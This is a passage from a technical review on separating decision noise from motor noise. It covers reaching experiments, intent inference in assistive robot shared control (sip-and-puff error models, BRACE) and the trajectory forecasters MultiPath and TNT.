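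The single-block reaches were not straight either. Reaches to the right tended to curve away from the empty left position, and reaches to the left occasionally veered right, although no block was there. If indecision were measured as deviation from a straight line, these trials would therefore appear to show some, even though they involved no choice.

### Six models of the curve

Chapman and Ludwig described the single-block reaches with an ex-Gaussian distribution, which is a Gaussian with an exponentially distributed amount added to it. The parameters μ and σ describe the Gaussian part, and τ sets the length of the tail on one side. They fitted the distribution separately to each person's left and right reaches, then asked what had to change to describe the reaches in each choice condition.

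| Model | Effect of the choice on curvature | New parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Null | None | 0 |
| Location | Shifts every reach by a similar amount | 2 |
| Scale | Widens the spread in both directions | 2 |
| Skew | Lengthens the tail toward the rejected block | 2 |
| Free | Replaces the whole distribution | 6 |
| Mixture | Changes some reaches and leaves the rest alone | 7 |

In the mixture model, the probability density of a curvature c is

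P(c) = (1 − w) B(c) + w D(c),

where B is the distribution from the single-block reaches, D is a new ex-Gaussian for the reaches that the choice affected, and w is the weight of D.

A model with more parameters usually fits better, so Chapman and Ludwig compared the models with the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty for each parameter. For 240 reaches, the mixture has to raise the log-likelihood by about 19 to score better than the null model. It did for all five people in the hard condition and for four of them in the easy condition, where the null model was best for the fifth.

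The mixture model fit best because most reaches in the choice conditions looked like single-block reaches, while a minority curved much more. The location model could not describe both groups, since a shift large enough to account for the most curved reaches would have worsened the fit to the rest. A model with a longer tail fit better, but some people's curvatures formed a second, smaller peak that a single ex-Gaussian cannot produce.

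Of the six models, the free model is the closest to a single-noise model, because it uses one distribution for every reach, whatever caused the curvature. The mixture's advantage over it is therefore evidence for separating the two sources of noise. Part of that advantage may reflect the mixture's greater flexibility, but the mixture could not adjust B, which was already fixed from the single-block trials.

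### How many reaches did the choice affect?

The weight w averaged 0.14 (range 0 to 0.20) in the easy condition and 0.29 (range 0.17 to 0.57) in the hard condition. Taken at face value, these weights mean that motor noise alone could account for about 86% of reaches in easy choices and 71% in hard ones, although for one person the choice affected more than half of the hard reaches.

Chapman and Ludwig prefer another measure, because D can overlap heavily with B, which makes the weight hard to interpret. For each reach, they calculated the probability that it came from D:

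w D(c) / (w D(c) + (1 − w) B(c)).

Before classifying each reach, they fitted the mixture to all the others, so that no reach could influence its own classification. Depending on the person, between 8% and 31% of hard reaches had a probability of at least 0.75 of being influenced by indecision. They conclude from this that indecision influenced only a minority of hard reaches.

This criterion is strict. For a person with w = 0.23, a reach that is four times as probable under D as under B has only a 0.54 probability of coming from D, and the ratio must be about ten for that probability to reach 0.75. Ten reaches at 0.54 would all count as unaffected, though under the model five or six of them would be expected to come from D. The figures of 8% to 31% are therefore better interpreted as the share of reaches that clearly show an effect. The weights are a better guide to the total share of affected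 reaches, although they are less certain.

The single-block trials could also make the estimates too low. Chapman and Ludwig mixed them in with the choice trials, so people didn't know in advance where a block would appear or whether there would be two. Some of the variation in B may come from this uncertainty, and separate sessions of single-block reaches might have left more variation to attribute to the choice. But the estimates could instead be too high, because each person made only about 60 single-block reaches to each side, so B may understate how often a hand strays far by chance.

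The experiment cannot establish a typical value of w from five people of similar age, especially when the estimates differ by a factor of three. But each person completed enough trials to provide convincing evidence that both kinds of reach exist.

Relying on one measure of curvature is a more serious limitation. If a hand swings toward the rejected block and then overshoots to the other side, the two areas cancel and the reach can look unaffected. The measure also ignores timing. Movements took about 15 ms longer on average in hard choices than in easy ones, so indecision may have slowed some reaches without bending them. Curvature compatible with motor noise therefore doesn't show that the decision had no effect on the reach.

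The analysis also leaves out trials in which people picked up the wrong block, which happened on about 5% of hard trials and 1.5% of easy ones. Those errors are the closest this experiment comes to decision noise as the two-level model defines it. The curves therefore describe only how people arrived at a correct choice.

### Evidence that plans compete

There are good reasons to think that people prepare several movements at once. Chapman and Ludwig cite recordings in which the premotor cortex, a brain area involved in planning movement, was active for several possible reaches before one of them won. Christopoulos and Schrater (2015), in *Dynamic Integration of Value Information into a Common Probability Currency*, built a model in which this competition continues while the hand is moving. Each target j has its own controller, which recommends a command uⱼ. The hand follows a weighted average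 of the recommendations, Σ dⱼuⱼ, with weights

dⱼ = pⱼ exp(−λCⱼ) / Σ pᵢ exp(−λCᵢ).

Here pⱼ is the probability that target j will bring a reward, and Cⱼ is the expected cost of reaching it from the hand's current position. The formula is a softmax, but it sets the proportions of a blend instead of the probability of choosing each target. As the hand approaches one target, the cost of reaching it falls and that target's weight rises, until it determines the movement almost completely.

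Simulations with this model reproduced several findings from experiments in which people had to start moving before they learned which target was correct. People set off toward a point between two equally likely targets and turned once they knew. Their hands started closer to a target that had been correct on recent trials, and closer to the side of the screen that had more targets. A model in which people commit to one target before moving cannot easily explain these paths.

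However, heading for the middle is sensible when people will learn which object to reach for only during the movement, much as it was sensible for Kappen's spider to delay choosing a route. In the block task, people could see everything they needed from the start, so evidence that people blend when they learn the target late does not show that they also blend in this task.

Competition in the brain doesn't necessarily bend the hand's path, either. Arakeri, Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Shapes Neural Dynamics in Motor Cortex During Reaching*, recorded from a monkey that often had to guess which of two targets would be correct, using colors that signaled the odds. When the odds were closer to even, the premotor activity for left and right reaches was more alike, and the monkey could switch targets slightly faster. Yet its uncorrected reaches looked the same at all levels of uncertainty.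 The targets were on opposite sides of the starting point, with no useful path between them, so this is weak evidence about how people reach for one of two blocks that are both in front of them.

A path can also bend toward something the person never considered choosing. In *Computer mouse tracking reveals motor signatures in a cognitive task*, Lins and Schöner (2019) asked people to move a cursor to, for example, the blue item to the left of the red one. The paths bent toward other blue items, as competition between possible answers would predict, but also toward red items, which could not be the answer. People may also veer toward an obstacle before avoiding it. In *An integrative computational approach for obstacle avoidance during action selection*, Zhong, Pouratian and colleagues (2026) reproduced this behavior in simulations that blend approach and avoidance and add signal-dependent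 motor noise, but they compared the simulated paths with human reaches only qualitatively.

Curvature has done poorly as a measure of differences between people. Grenke, Scherbaum and Schoemann (2025), in *Exploring the synthesis of mouse cursor tracking and drift diffusion modeling*, had 103 people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, and fitted a diffusion model to their answers and response times. Standard measures of curvature did not correlate with drift rate. The best predictor of drift rate, a measure of how irregular the sideways movement was, explained only 19% of the variance in drift rate. Three cursor measures together explained 69% of the variance in non-decision time, which includes the time needed to carry out the movement. Curvature could still reveal differences between easy and hard trials for the same person, but this study did not test that.

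### Can changes of mind explain both?

A mixture of unaffected reaches and changes of mind can explain much of this evidence. Several plans may compete, but on most trials one wins before the hand moves, and the reach looks like any other. *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions* (2025) describes such a model, in which groups of neurons for the two targets inhibit each other and the reach begins only when one group's activity crosses a threshold. A hard choice takes longer to settle, so under time pressure more reaches will start in the wrong direction.

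Later evidence can reverse even a genuine decision. In *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* (2025), patients under no time pressure changed their minds during about 10% of mouse movements. A model in which evidence kept accumulating after the first decision could predict when they did.

The average curve would then grow with difficulty even if most reaches stayed the same. Suppose a change of mind adds 0.2 to a reach's curvature, and reaches without one have no added curvature. If changes of mind rise from 5% to 15% of reaches, the average rises by 0.02, about the increase Chapman and Ludwig measured between easy and hard choices.

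But two groups are probably not quite enough. Chapman and Ludwig counted a change of mind only if the hand first moved to the wrong side of the midline. Many reaches without that initial movement still fitted D better than B, and some changes of mind fitted B better. One person also made reaches that curved unusually far away from the rejected block. The choice therefore also had milder effects, which could come from early corrections or from blending on a minority of trials.

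Wulff and colleagues found that the cursor slowed down partway along every type of path that wasn't straight, including gently curved ones. This suggests that people made a few separate movements and corrected their course between them. If so, a bend shows that the person's preference differed at two or three moments, but not how it developed in between.

### Guessing the target of someone else's reach

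An observer trying to predict the target before the hand arrives cares less about the bend in the movement than about where it is likely to end. In *Modeling human intention inference in continuous 3D domains*, Qian, Kryven and colleagues (2021) studied how people make this prediction. They filmed two actors reaching for one of up to 18 objects on a table. The actors reached while standing, starting from a chair, or past a transparent barrier. Observers watched a video or animation of each reach that stopped partway through, then clicked on the object they thought the actor wanted. The actors always knew their target, so their reaches involved no indecision about which object to take.

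The researchers then tried to predict the observers' guesses. Their main model simulated a body with realistic proportions and joints, and found low-effort movements from the actor's current posture to each object. It gave each object a likelihood proportional to

exp(−β × distance between the simulated and observed wrist paths),

and treated all objects as equally likely beforehand. The body determines the expected path, but a single β covers every departure from it, so this is not a two-level model.

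Qian and colleagues compared the body model with three simple rules. One favored objects close to the wrist, and the other two extended the wrist's recent path as a straight line or a parabola. Across three experiments with 140 observers in total, the body model's advantage was clearest early in reaches past the barrier. In one example, it identified an object behind the barrier as soon as the arm began to lift, whereas the parabola rule did so only after the wrist had passed its highest point.

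Elsewhere the body model had little or no advantage. Late in a reach, the simple rules predicted the guesses about as well, and the parabola did better in some standing reaches. The body model may have been at a disadvantage because the position recordings were noisy and its simulated body couldn't stand on tiptoe or stretch as the actors sometimes did.

All these scores measure agreement with the observers, who were often wrong about the target. They show when people seem to take the actor's body into account, but not how much a body model would improve a machine's guesses. To measure that, a researcher would have to score the same four models against the objects the actors picked up.

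## Assistive robots: what the user meant and what the hand did

In shared control, a person and a computer steer a robot together, and the computer tries to infer what the person wants so that it can help. Many of these systems are for people with severe motor impairments, who may operate a robot arm or a powered wheelchair with a joystick, a head array (a set of switches they press with the head) or a sip-and-puff device. A sip-and-puff device detects whether the person sucks or blows on a straw.

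These devices have fewer signals than a robot arm has ways to move. *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation* (Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall, 2024) explains that the usual solution is to divide the movements into modes. On the arm used in the study, a soft puff or sip moves the arm along one dimension, and a hard one switches to another dimension. If a user means to puff softly but blows slightly too hard, the arm changes mode instead of moving, and the next soft puff sends it in an unexpected direction.

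The computer therefore has to decide which commands to follow. According to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), giving the computer more authority reduces noise but may also suppress a genuine change in what the user wants.

### A chain from goal to command

Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, modeled each command as the end of a chain. The user has a goal g and chooses a task action a that serves it, such as moving forward. They then intend a physical action i, such as a soft puff. The device measures a physical action m, which may differ from i, and a fixed rule turns m into a command to the robot. Given m, the probability of each task action is

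P(a | m) ∝ P(a) × Σ P(m | i) P(i | a), summed over i.

P(a) comes from a model of what a user with each possible goal would do, and decision noise would belong in this term. P(i | a) describes how well the user remembers which physical action produces which task action. P(m | i) covers execution errors.

A sip-and-puff device has four physical actions (hard and soft puffs, hard and soft sips), so P(m | i) is a table of 16 probabilities. Execution errors in this model are discrete slips, not Gaussian scatter around a target. The table can describe a user whose soft puffs often come out hard but whose hard puffs are reliable, or one who sometimes sips instead of puffing.

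Suppose the device registers a hard puff, which switches mode, at a moment when 95% of users would want to move forward and 5% would want to switch. It registers 20% of this user's soft puffs and 95% of their hard puffs as hard. If the user remembers the controls perfectly, the probability that they wanted to move forward is 0.95 × 0.2 / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.95), or 80%.

Suppose the user also confuses the two kinds of puff 10% of the time. When they want to move forward, the device measures a hard puff with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 28%, and the probability that they wanted to move forward when it measures a hard puff rises to 86%. The calculation uses only the combined 28%, so commands recorded during the task can't show how much of it comes from poor memory and how much from poor breath control.

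Gopinath and colleagues therefore measured the two tables separately for each person. In one test, participants saw a picture of a task action and selected the physical action that would produce it. They repeated the training and this test until they reached a minimum level of skill. In the other test, which is equivalent to calibration trials with a known target, participants read the name of a physical action, such as "soft puff", and tried to perform it on the device. Both tests allowed five seconds per trial. The 2021 version of *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* adds that time pressure and mental fatigue can interfere with memory for the controls, so a test taken in calm conditions may understate the errors people make during a real task.

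### Blocking a command or replacing it

After every command, the computer finds the most probable task action and the physical action that should produce it. If that physical action differs from the measured one, and the probabilities are not too evenly spread, the computer intervenes. Otherwise, the user's command goes through unchanged. Gopinath and colleagues tried two interventions. Filtering blocks the command, and correction replaces it with the inferred one.

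Ten people tested the system by using a sip-and-puff device to steer a simulated robot along set paths on a screen. They could move the robot horizontally, move it vertically or rotate it, but only one at a time, so they often had to switch modes. Each person had 12 trials with filtering, 12 with correction and 12 with no assistance as a baseline. Each trial had a time limit of 50 seconds.

People finished fastest with correction, which also raised the success rate and reduced the workload they reported. In successful trials, people with either kind of assistance used the minimum of five mode switches, whereas unassisted people used up to three times as many.

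Filtering was slower than no assistance because it always blocked inefficient mode switches. There were three modes, so two switches in one direction had the same effect as one switch in the other, and an unassisted person who went the long way around still reached the intended mode. That person may have intended every puff, but the model gave inefficient choices little probability, so it treated a poor decision as a slip.

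Correction clearly helped, but that doesn't show that the error tables were responsible. Because the computer had the correct path in advance, a simpler system could have replaced every inefficient command without modeling the user's breath or memory. Gopinath and colleagues did not test such a system. They also measured how well people completed the task, but not how often the computer inferred the right intention.

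A pilot study gives some support for modeling the device. When the researchers restricted a joystick and a head array to the same few signals as the sip-and-puff device, people performed similarly on all three, and worse than with the usual joystick and head-array controls. Many errors on these devices may therefore come from how the controls map to movements, not just from the difficulty of the physical action.

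### Tests on a real arm

The computer controlling a real robot arm rarely has access to the path the user intends. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues removed the need for it. Their system predicts where the arm would go if it followed the current command, and intervenes only if the arm would hit a known object. It then treats the command as unintended, infers the task action from the timing of recent commands, and uses the user's error tables to choose a replacement. If the result is too uncertain, it blocks the command.

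Two people with spinal cord injuries used the system to take a cup from a shelf and put it on a table. Each made two attempts with assistance and two without. Neither had any collisions with assistance. Without it, the first participant had two in total and the second had 11. The second participant's average time fell from about 490 to 350 seconds with assistance, although they completed only one of the two attempts in each condition. The first participant's time hardly changed.

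The system checks for collisions before it infers intent, so a computer that only blocked dangerous commands might have prevented as many collisions. There are also signs that the inference was unreliable. The second participant's mode switches rose from 261 to 377 over two attempts, which Nejati Javaremi and colleagues suggest could reflect either useful corrections or wrong guesses. The threshold for intervening was lenient. With four possible task actions, it would allow a correction even if the most likely action had a probability of 50% and the other three split the rest equally. Both participants found the robot obstructive.

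The error tables were also harder to measure than in the simulation. Participants had to watch the arm move and name the matching physical action, which confused the first participant and probably made their memory for the controls look worse than it was. In *Interface-level Intent Inference for Environment-agnostic Robot Teleoperation Assistance*, Loke and Argall (2025) replaced the tables with a neural network that infers the intended puff or sip from how the signal changes over time. In their study of people with spinal cord injuries, assistance based on this network reduced collisions, and participants preferred it to the unmodified controls.

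### Linking the amount of help to the guess

Correcting single puffs leaves open how much a computer should help with a continuous movement. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, introduced a system called BRACE that blends the user's input h with the input w of an expert controller:

movement = (1 − γ)h + γw.

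The assistance level γ runs from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the expert does. BRACE sets γ based on the probabilities of all possible goals and on the situation, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

To see why the full set of probabilities helps, suppose goal A is 60% likely and requires γ = 0.9, while goal B is 40% likely and requires γ = 0.1. If the loss is the squared difference between the chosen γ and the required one, acting on the likelier goal alone gives an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.256. The best compromise, γ = 0.58, reduces it to 0.154. The benefit grows with the square of the difference between the required levels and disappears if they are all the same.

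BRACE infers the goal with a Boltzmann model of the user's inputs:

P(h | g) ∝ exp(−β × cost), with cost = 0.7 × (angle away from the goal) + 0.3 × (relative error in strength).

Farhadi and colleagues set β to 10 after fitting the model to 1,968 cursor paths with known goals. On new paths, the most probable goal was correct 75% of the time after a quarter of the path and 91% after half.

This is a single-noise model because β covers both indecision and an unsteady hand. Suppose two goals are 30 degrees apart from the user's position, and an input of the right strength points straight at one of them. The model gives that goal odds of exp(10 × 0.7 × 0.52), with the angle in radians, or about 39 to 1. If the user's inputs scatter around the intended direction with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, a Gaussian model would give odds of exp(4.5), or 90 to 1, so 39 to 1 is slightly cautious. But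 if the standard deviation is 30 degrees, the correct odds are exp(0.5), or 1.6 to 1. BRACE's odds would therefore be far too high for a user with a severe tremor unless someone refitted β.

The model also multiplies the probabilities of successive inputs as if their errors were independent. Motor errors persist over time, so this makes the model overconfident about the user's goal. Farhadi and colleagues smooth the goal probabilities over time and calibrate them against known outcomes, which should reduce the overconfidence.

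After this initial fitting, further training adjusts the goal inference and the choice of γ together to improve task performance. Joint training raised the success rate to 94.9%, from 81.5% for a version whose goal inference stayed fixed. Because the training rewards progress and safety as well as identifying the right goal, goal probabilities that lead to good steering may not be the best estimate of what the user wants.

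### BRACE with real and simulated users

Twelve people used a game controller to move a cursor to targets among obstacles. Each did 72 trials in each of five conditions, including one in which they set γ themselves. Two conditions used earlier systems, DQN and IDA. DQN learns to assist without explicitly representing the user's goals, and IDA steps in only when the expert's action seems better than the user's.

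| Condition | Success rate | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 72.1% | 8.44 |
| User sets γ | 86.8% | 4.50 |
| DQN | 89.8% | 5.62 |
| IDA | 92.5% | 5.07 |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 |

BRACE typically began a trial with γ around 0.28 and raised it to about 0.74 as the goal became clearer. Its display also highlighted the inferred goal and showed how much help it was giving. Farhadi and colleagues credit this display for much of users' high satisfaction. According to *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), people often keep steering after a robot has inferred the right goal because they can't tell that it has. Some of BRACE's advantage may therefore come from better communication.

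The researchers screened participants for neurological conditions that affect movement, so the results may not apply to many of the people such systems are meant to help. In a smaller test, five people did about equally well with the game controller and a joystick that measures force, but the test did not compare users with different impairments.

Farhadi and colleagues also tested BRACE on two simulated robot arms. In the first test, a simulated user followed an expert's plan with Gaussian noise added at every step. BRACE reached 4.8 goals per minute, compared with 3.7 for IDA and 2.4 without assistance. This user always had the right plan, so the result shows that BRACE can smooth out execution noise but doesn't show whether it can deal with poor decisions. In the second test, the user had to put a cube in one of three similar bins. BRACE succeeded in 86% of attempts, DQN in 74% and IDA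 in 68%.

To simulate users realistically, the researchers started with smooth paths to the goal and added noise that carries over from one step to the next:

yₙ = 0.5yₙ₋₁ + 0.5xₙ,

where xₙ is a new Gaussian error. They calibrated the noise on 798 cursor paths from 23 people. However, these people did not move the cursor by hand. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (EEG), and a decoder translated it into movement, so the deviations include the decoder's errors. Farhadi and colleagues argue that the patterns carry over to other devices because joystick paths are similarly smooth, but similar smoothness doesn't establish that the errors have the same size or causes.

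The formula also doesn't quite match the noise they describe. They report a spectral slope of −1.59, but the formula's spectrum is never steeper than about −1.3. The slope measures how quickly fluctuations weaken at higher frequencies, and is 0 for independent errors and about −2 for a random walk. The correlation between the formula's errors also halves with every step, so a hundred of them estimate the average error about as precisely as 33 independent errors would. For the most persistent errors in Cao and colleagues' simulations of remote control, the equivalent number is only five.

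BRACE still performed above 92% of the optimum when the researchers varied the slope from −1.2 to −1.8 and the size of the noise from 1.5% to 5% of the path's length. But these variations are all of the same general kind. The test did not include discrete slips, severe tremor or users who misunderstand the controls.

BRACE is better evidence for adjusting assistance to uncertainty than for separating decision noise from execution noise. None of the comparisons included a version of BRACE that models the user's motor errors separately, which would be the natural test of whether the separation improves its inferences.

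### Errors that come from mistaken beliefs

A user can also issue the command they intended and still get the wrong result, because they misunderstand what the command does. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, treat this as the main cause of apparent mistakes. They model people as choosing actions by a softmax over the total reward they expect from each one, given their own, possibly wrong, beliefs about how actions change the state. A driver who brakes too late on ice may value safety as much as anyone but expect the car to stop sooner.

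To learn these beliefs, the observer gives the person tasks with known rewards and finds the beliefs that would make the person's actions most probable. One task is not enough, because if the person is trying to reach a single target, the observer could explain anything they do by assuming they believe every action leads there. With several targets, the same beliefs have to explain the person's actions toward all of them.

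Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the possible beliefs. In this version, a person in state s expects action a to have the effect that some other action b really has, with probability f(b | s, a). For example, someone who thinks the left button moves them down presses it when they want to move down. These probabilities link the action a person took to the one whose effect they wanted, much like the result of Gopinath and colleagues' calculation. The two models can therefore fit the same recorded commands while explaining them in opposite ways.

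The distinction matters for reward inference. In a grid world, Reddy and colleagues simulated a user with scrambled beliefs about which direction each button moved. A standard Boltzmann method inferred the wrong rewards because it assumed the user understood the controls. When the researchers first learned the user's beliefs from other tasks, the same method recovered accurate rewards. A rival method that tried to learn beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than random guessing but much worse than this two-stage approach. Modeling the source of the errors improved the inference here, but the simulated user made exactly the kind of error the model assumed.

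Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Reddy and colleagues inferred the players' beliefs from unassisted play, treating each of nine possible landing sites as a separate task. The best explanation was that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. For each input, the assistance software used those beliefs to compute where the player expected the craft to go next, then selected the action that would take it there in the real game. This calculation did not require the location of the landing site.

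Each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. With assistance, they landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

These results show that the learned model was useful, but not that it correctly described the players' beliefs. A player who understands the game perfectly but reacts slowly might also play as if the game ran more slowly. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would help such a player too. The researchers found the same model of beliefs for each player as for earlier players, which could mean that they all shared a misconception about the physics or had similar physical limits. The only baseline was unassisted play, so the study did not compare the model of mistaken beliefs with one of slow or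 noisy responses.

### Telling a slip from a false belief

Asking users what they intend before each command would give the most direct evidence. Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected such data in *Curating User-Defined Interface Maps For Robot Teleoperation*. Ten people without motor impairments watched a wheelchair or a robot arm make a series of movements. For each movement, they said aloud which command they wanted to use, then issued that command. If someone says "soft puff" and the sip-and-puff device measures a hard one, the error came after the decision. Wrong activations were among the most common errors on every device the researchers analyzed, and were especially frequent with sip-and-puff.

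Because participants chose their own commands, they could not be wrong about what a command was supposed to do. To detect false beliefs, an experimenter would have to keep the controls fixed and ask what effect the user expects. A user who says "soft puff, to move forward" when a soft puff moves the arm backward has a false belief, however accurately they puff. Asking about every command would be impractical in daily use, and speaking may change how people act, but a short session could provide labels for testing a model.

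Repeated trials help as well, if the experimenter keeps each person's data separate. A 20% error rate across ten people could mean that everyone slips on one trial in five, or that two people have misunderstood a control and get it wrong every time. But a consistent error can also be a motor error, since someone may always blow too hard.

Changing the controls would show whether a user's errors come from poor breath control or from misunderstanding the controls. Suppose the robot often registers a hard puff when the task calls for a soft one. If the experimenter swaps the functions of soft and hard puffs and explains the change, a user with poor breath control will still often puff hard when trying to puff softly. An error caused by misunderstanding the old controls should disappear once the user has learned the new ones.

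An experimenter could pause *Lunar Lander* and ask players where the craft will be a second later. Players who underestimate gravity should place it too high, while players who only react slowly should not. Reddy and colleagues mention that people may also understand the physics but use a simpler version when they have to plan quickly. The test could reveal this too, because those players would answer correctly during the pause and still crash when the game resumed.

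## Traffic forecasting: separate uncertainty about destination and path

A self-driving car has to predict where other road users will go, but it can't ask them or test how steadily they steer. *MultiPath* (Chai, Sapp and colleagues, 2019) describes a forecasting model from the self-driving company Waymo that has the same structure as the two-level model but learns both levels from recorded traffic. The paper distinguishes intent uncertainty, about what a road user means to do, from control uncertainty, about how they will do it.

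### Anchors for intent, Gaussians for control

MultiPath represents intents with a fixed set of K anchor trajectories, typical paths such as a gentle left turn. The anchors usually came from k-means clustering, which divides recorded trajectories into K groups and uses the average of each group as its anchor.

A neural network receives a top-down picture x of the road, the traffic lights and the recent positions of everyone nearby. It scores each anchor, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities πₖ(x).

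For every anchor and time step, the network also predicts an offset μₖₜ, which bends the anchor to fit the actual road, and a covariance Cₖₜ. The probability density of a future path s₁, …, s_T is then

p(s | x) = Σ πₖ(x) × Π Normal(sₜ; aₖₜ + μₖₜ(x), Cₖₜ(x)),

where aₖₜ is the position of anchor k at time t, the sum runs over anchors and the product over time steps. Like the clusters of pitches in xCTRL, this is a mixture of Gaussians, but here the weights and centers depend on the scene.

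The network learns by minimizing

loss = −Σ [log πₖ(x) + Σ log Normal(sₜ; aₖₜ + μₖₜ(x), Cₖₜ(x))].

The outer sum runs over the recorded trajectories and the inner sum over time steps. For each trajectory, k is the closest anchor. The first term rewards the network for giving that anchor a high probability. The second rewards it for predicting the positions accurately, with a spread that matches its errors.

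Training therefore treats the nearest anchor as the true intent, whereas the two-level model would account for every target that could have led to the movement. In the two-cup example, the unsteady hand landed at 4 cm, closer to the left cup, but had probably been reaching for the right one. MultiPath's rule would label this movement as a reach for the left cup.

The number of anchors also affects how the model divides the uncertainty. Suppose all drivers at a given spot have the same intention, and their positions along a line scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1 m. With one anchor, the model describes this correctly. With two, k-means puts an anchor about 0.8 m to each side of the mean, and training assigns half of the drivers to each. The model then predicts two equally likely intents, each with a control standard deviation of only 0.6 m. Nearly two-thirds of the variance has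 moved from control to intent, although the drivers still all have the same intention.

### How MultiPath compared with its rivals in 2019

Chai and colleagues first tried MultiPath on a simulated intersection where road users followed wavy paths left, straight on or right, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. With three anchors, MultiPath recovered these probabilities. A model with a single Gaussian path predicted the average of the three routes, with a spread that grew as the routes diverged.

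They then used about 200 hours of real driving data to predict paths up to six seconds ahead. The table shows the main results. Min-of-K is an alternative method that learns several paths directly instead of starting from fixed anchors. Log-likelihood measures how much probability density a model assigned to the true path, so higher is better. The other columns give the average distance from the true path in meters.

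| Model | Log-likelihood | Most likely path | Closest of five paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single path, no spread | – | 1.17 | – |
| Single Gaussian path | 3.64 | 1.41 | – |
| Min-of-K | 4.26 | 1.23 | 0.70 |
| MultiPath, no spread | – | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| MultiPath | 4.37 | 1.25 | 0.63 |

The log-likelihoods are averages per coordinate and time step, so MultiPath's lead of 0.73 over the single Gaussian means that it typically gave each true coordinate about twice the density. Min-of-K achieved most of that gain without anchors, which suggests that the main benefit came from allowing several paths. When limited to one path, MultiPath did no better than the simplest model in the table.

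### Destinations instead of anchors

A fixed anchor may not match any road in the scene. *TNT* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2020) replaced the anchors with candidate destinations, places where the road user might be at the end of the forecast. For vehicles, the candidates were points along the lanes on a map, at least one per meter. For pedestrians, who can walk almost anywhere, they were points on a grid around the person.

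TNT first uses a softmax to assign a probability to each of as many as 1,000 candidate destinations, and adjusts their exact positions. It then predicts one path to each of the 50 or so most likely destinations. Finally, it scores the complete paths with another softmax, removes near-duplicates and keeps a handful.

On Argoverse, a public dataset where the task is to predict three seconds ahead, the closest of TNT's six paths ended 1.29 m from the true position on average, compared with 1.68 m for MultiPath when the researchers rebuilt it with the same method of reading the scene. Most of the improvement came from TNT's final stage, since its error was still 1.63 m after the first two. Candidates a meter apart on one lane are near-duplicates, like the similar paths around an obstacle that Bobu and colleagues described, so the six most probable destinations may all represent the same maneuver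 until the final stage corrects this.

Zhao and colleagues also tested their assumption that one path per destination is enough. Sampling ten paths to each destination reduced the average error along the path only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.71 m. So over three seconds, most of the uncertainty that affects this measure is about where the road user will end up.

### What the two terms mean in a forecast

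Like the two-level model, MultiPath and TNT assume a hidden goal followed by a variable movement, and both sum over the possible goals. But their softmax scores are predictions, not rewards. Suppose 90% of cars at a junction turn right and 10% turn left. The network's scores for the two turns will differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. An observer who read the scores as rewards with λ = 1 would conclude that the typical driver slightly prefers the right turn, even if the drivers who turn right live on that side and would accept a long detour to get there. The scores can't be used to predict how drivers would respond if the road to the right closed, unless the training data include similar closures.

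The scores also change for reasons unrelated to preference. A red light makes a driver less likely to continue, even though they want to get home as much as before. Neither model has an equivalent of V(t, σ), the expected reward given a person's own accuracy.

The Gaussian term is just as far from a measure of motor noise. Suppose the sideways positions of cars in a lane vary by 0.2 m because of imprecise steering, by 0.4 m because drivers prefer different parts of the lane, and by another 0.4 m because of errors in the tracking sensors. If these are independent standard deviations, the total is

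√(0.2² + 0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.6 m,

three times the contribution from steering. A forecaster needs only the total.

Missing information about the scene has a similar effect. When Chai and colleagues removed the road markings and traffic lights from MultiPath's input, the average error of its most likely path rose from 1.25 to 1.45 m, even though the recorded driving was the same.

Even the choice of coordinates can create apparent noise. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) examines QCNet, a forecaster that measures spread along and across a vehicle's last observed heading. If the vehicle then follows a curve, these axes no longer match its direction of travel. Suppose the true standard deviations are 2 m along the path and 0.5 m across it, and the road has turned by 45 degrees. Along QCNet's axes, both standard deviations would be about 1.5 m, three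 times the true sideways spread. Knoche and colleagues attribute QCNet's unrealistically round distributions to this mismatch.

Better forecasts are therefore no evidence that a model has isolated motor noise. TNT forecasts more accurately than MultiPath, but it fixes the variance of its destinations in advance and trains the paths only to be close to the recorded ones, so it doesn't estimate a spread. To measure motor noise, a researcher would need something like calibration trials, in which drivers try to follow a marked line and an independent system checks the tracking error.

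### Do newer forecasters keep the split?

Many leading forecasting models still produce mixtures, but the components often don't correspond to intentions. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict 64 paths and train only the one closest to what happened. It shows that this training behaves like k-means and splits a single intention, such as turning right, among many paths. Each of these paths gets a low probability even if a right turn is very likely.

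The effect on forecasts can be large. Wu and colleagues tested a model called Wayformer on the nuScenes driving dataset. Of its five most probable paths, the closest ended 8.3 m from the true position on average. Merging neighboring paths into five groups reduced this to 3.1 m. In another test, they kept the same paths but retrained the probabilities. They used Bayes' rule to share each recorded trajectory among all the paths that could explain it, much as the two-level model does with targets. This reduced the error to 5.7 m on nuScenes, but by only about 6% on Waymo's data.

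The model that leads Knoche and colleagues' comparison on Waymo's data goes further and gives up persistent intents. Waymo held no formal challenge in 2026, although Waymo's *Challenges* page says its leaderboards remain active, so this ranking covers only the models the researchers chose to include. Their model, DONUT-NLL, lets the weights of the mixture change at every time step. In simplified notation, with pₖₜ for the density of component k at time t, it replaces

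Σ πₖ Π pₖₜ(sₜ) with Π Σ πₖₜ pₖₜ(sₜ).

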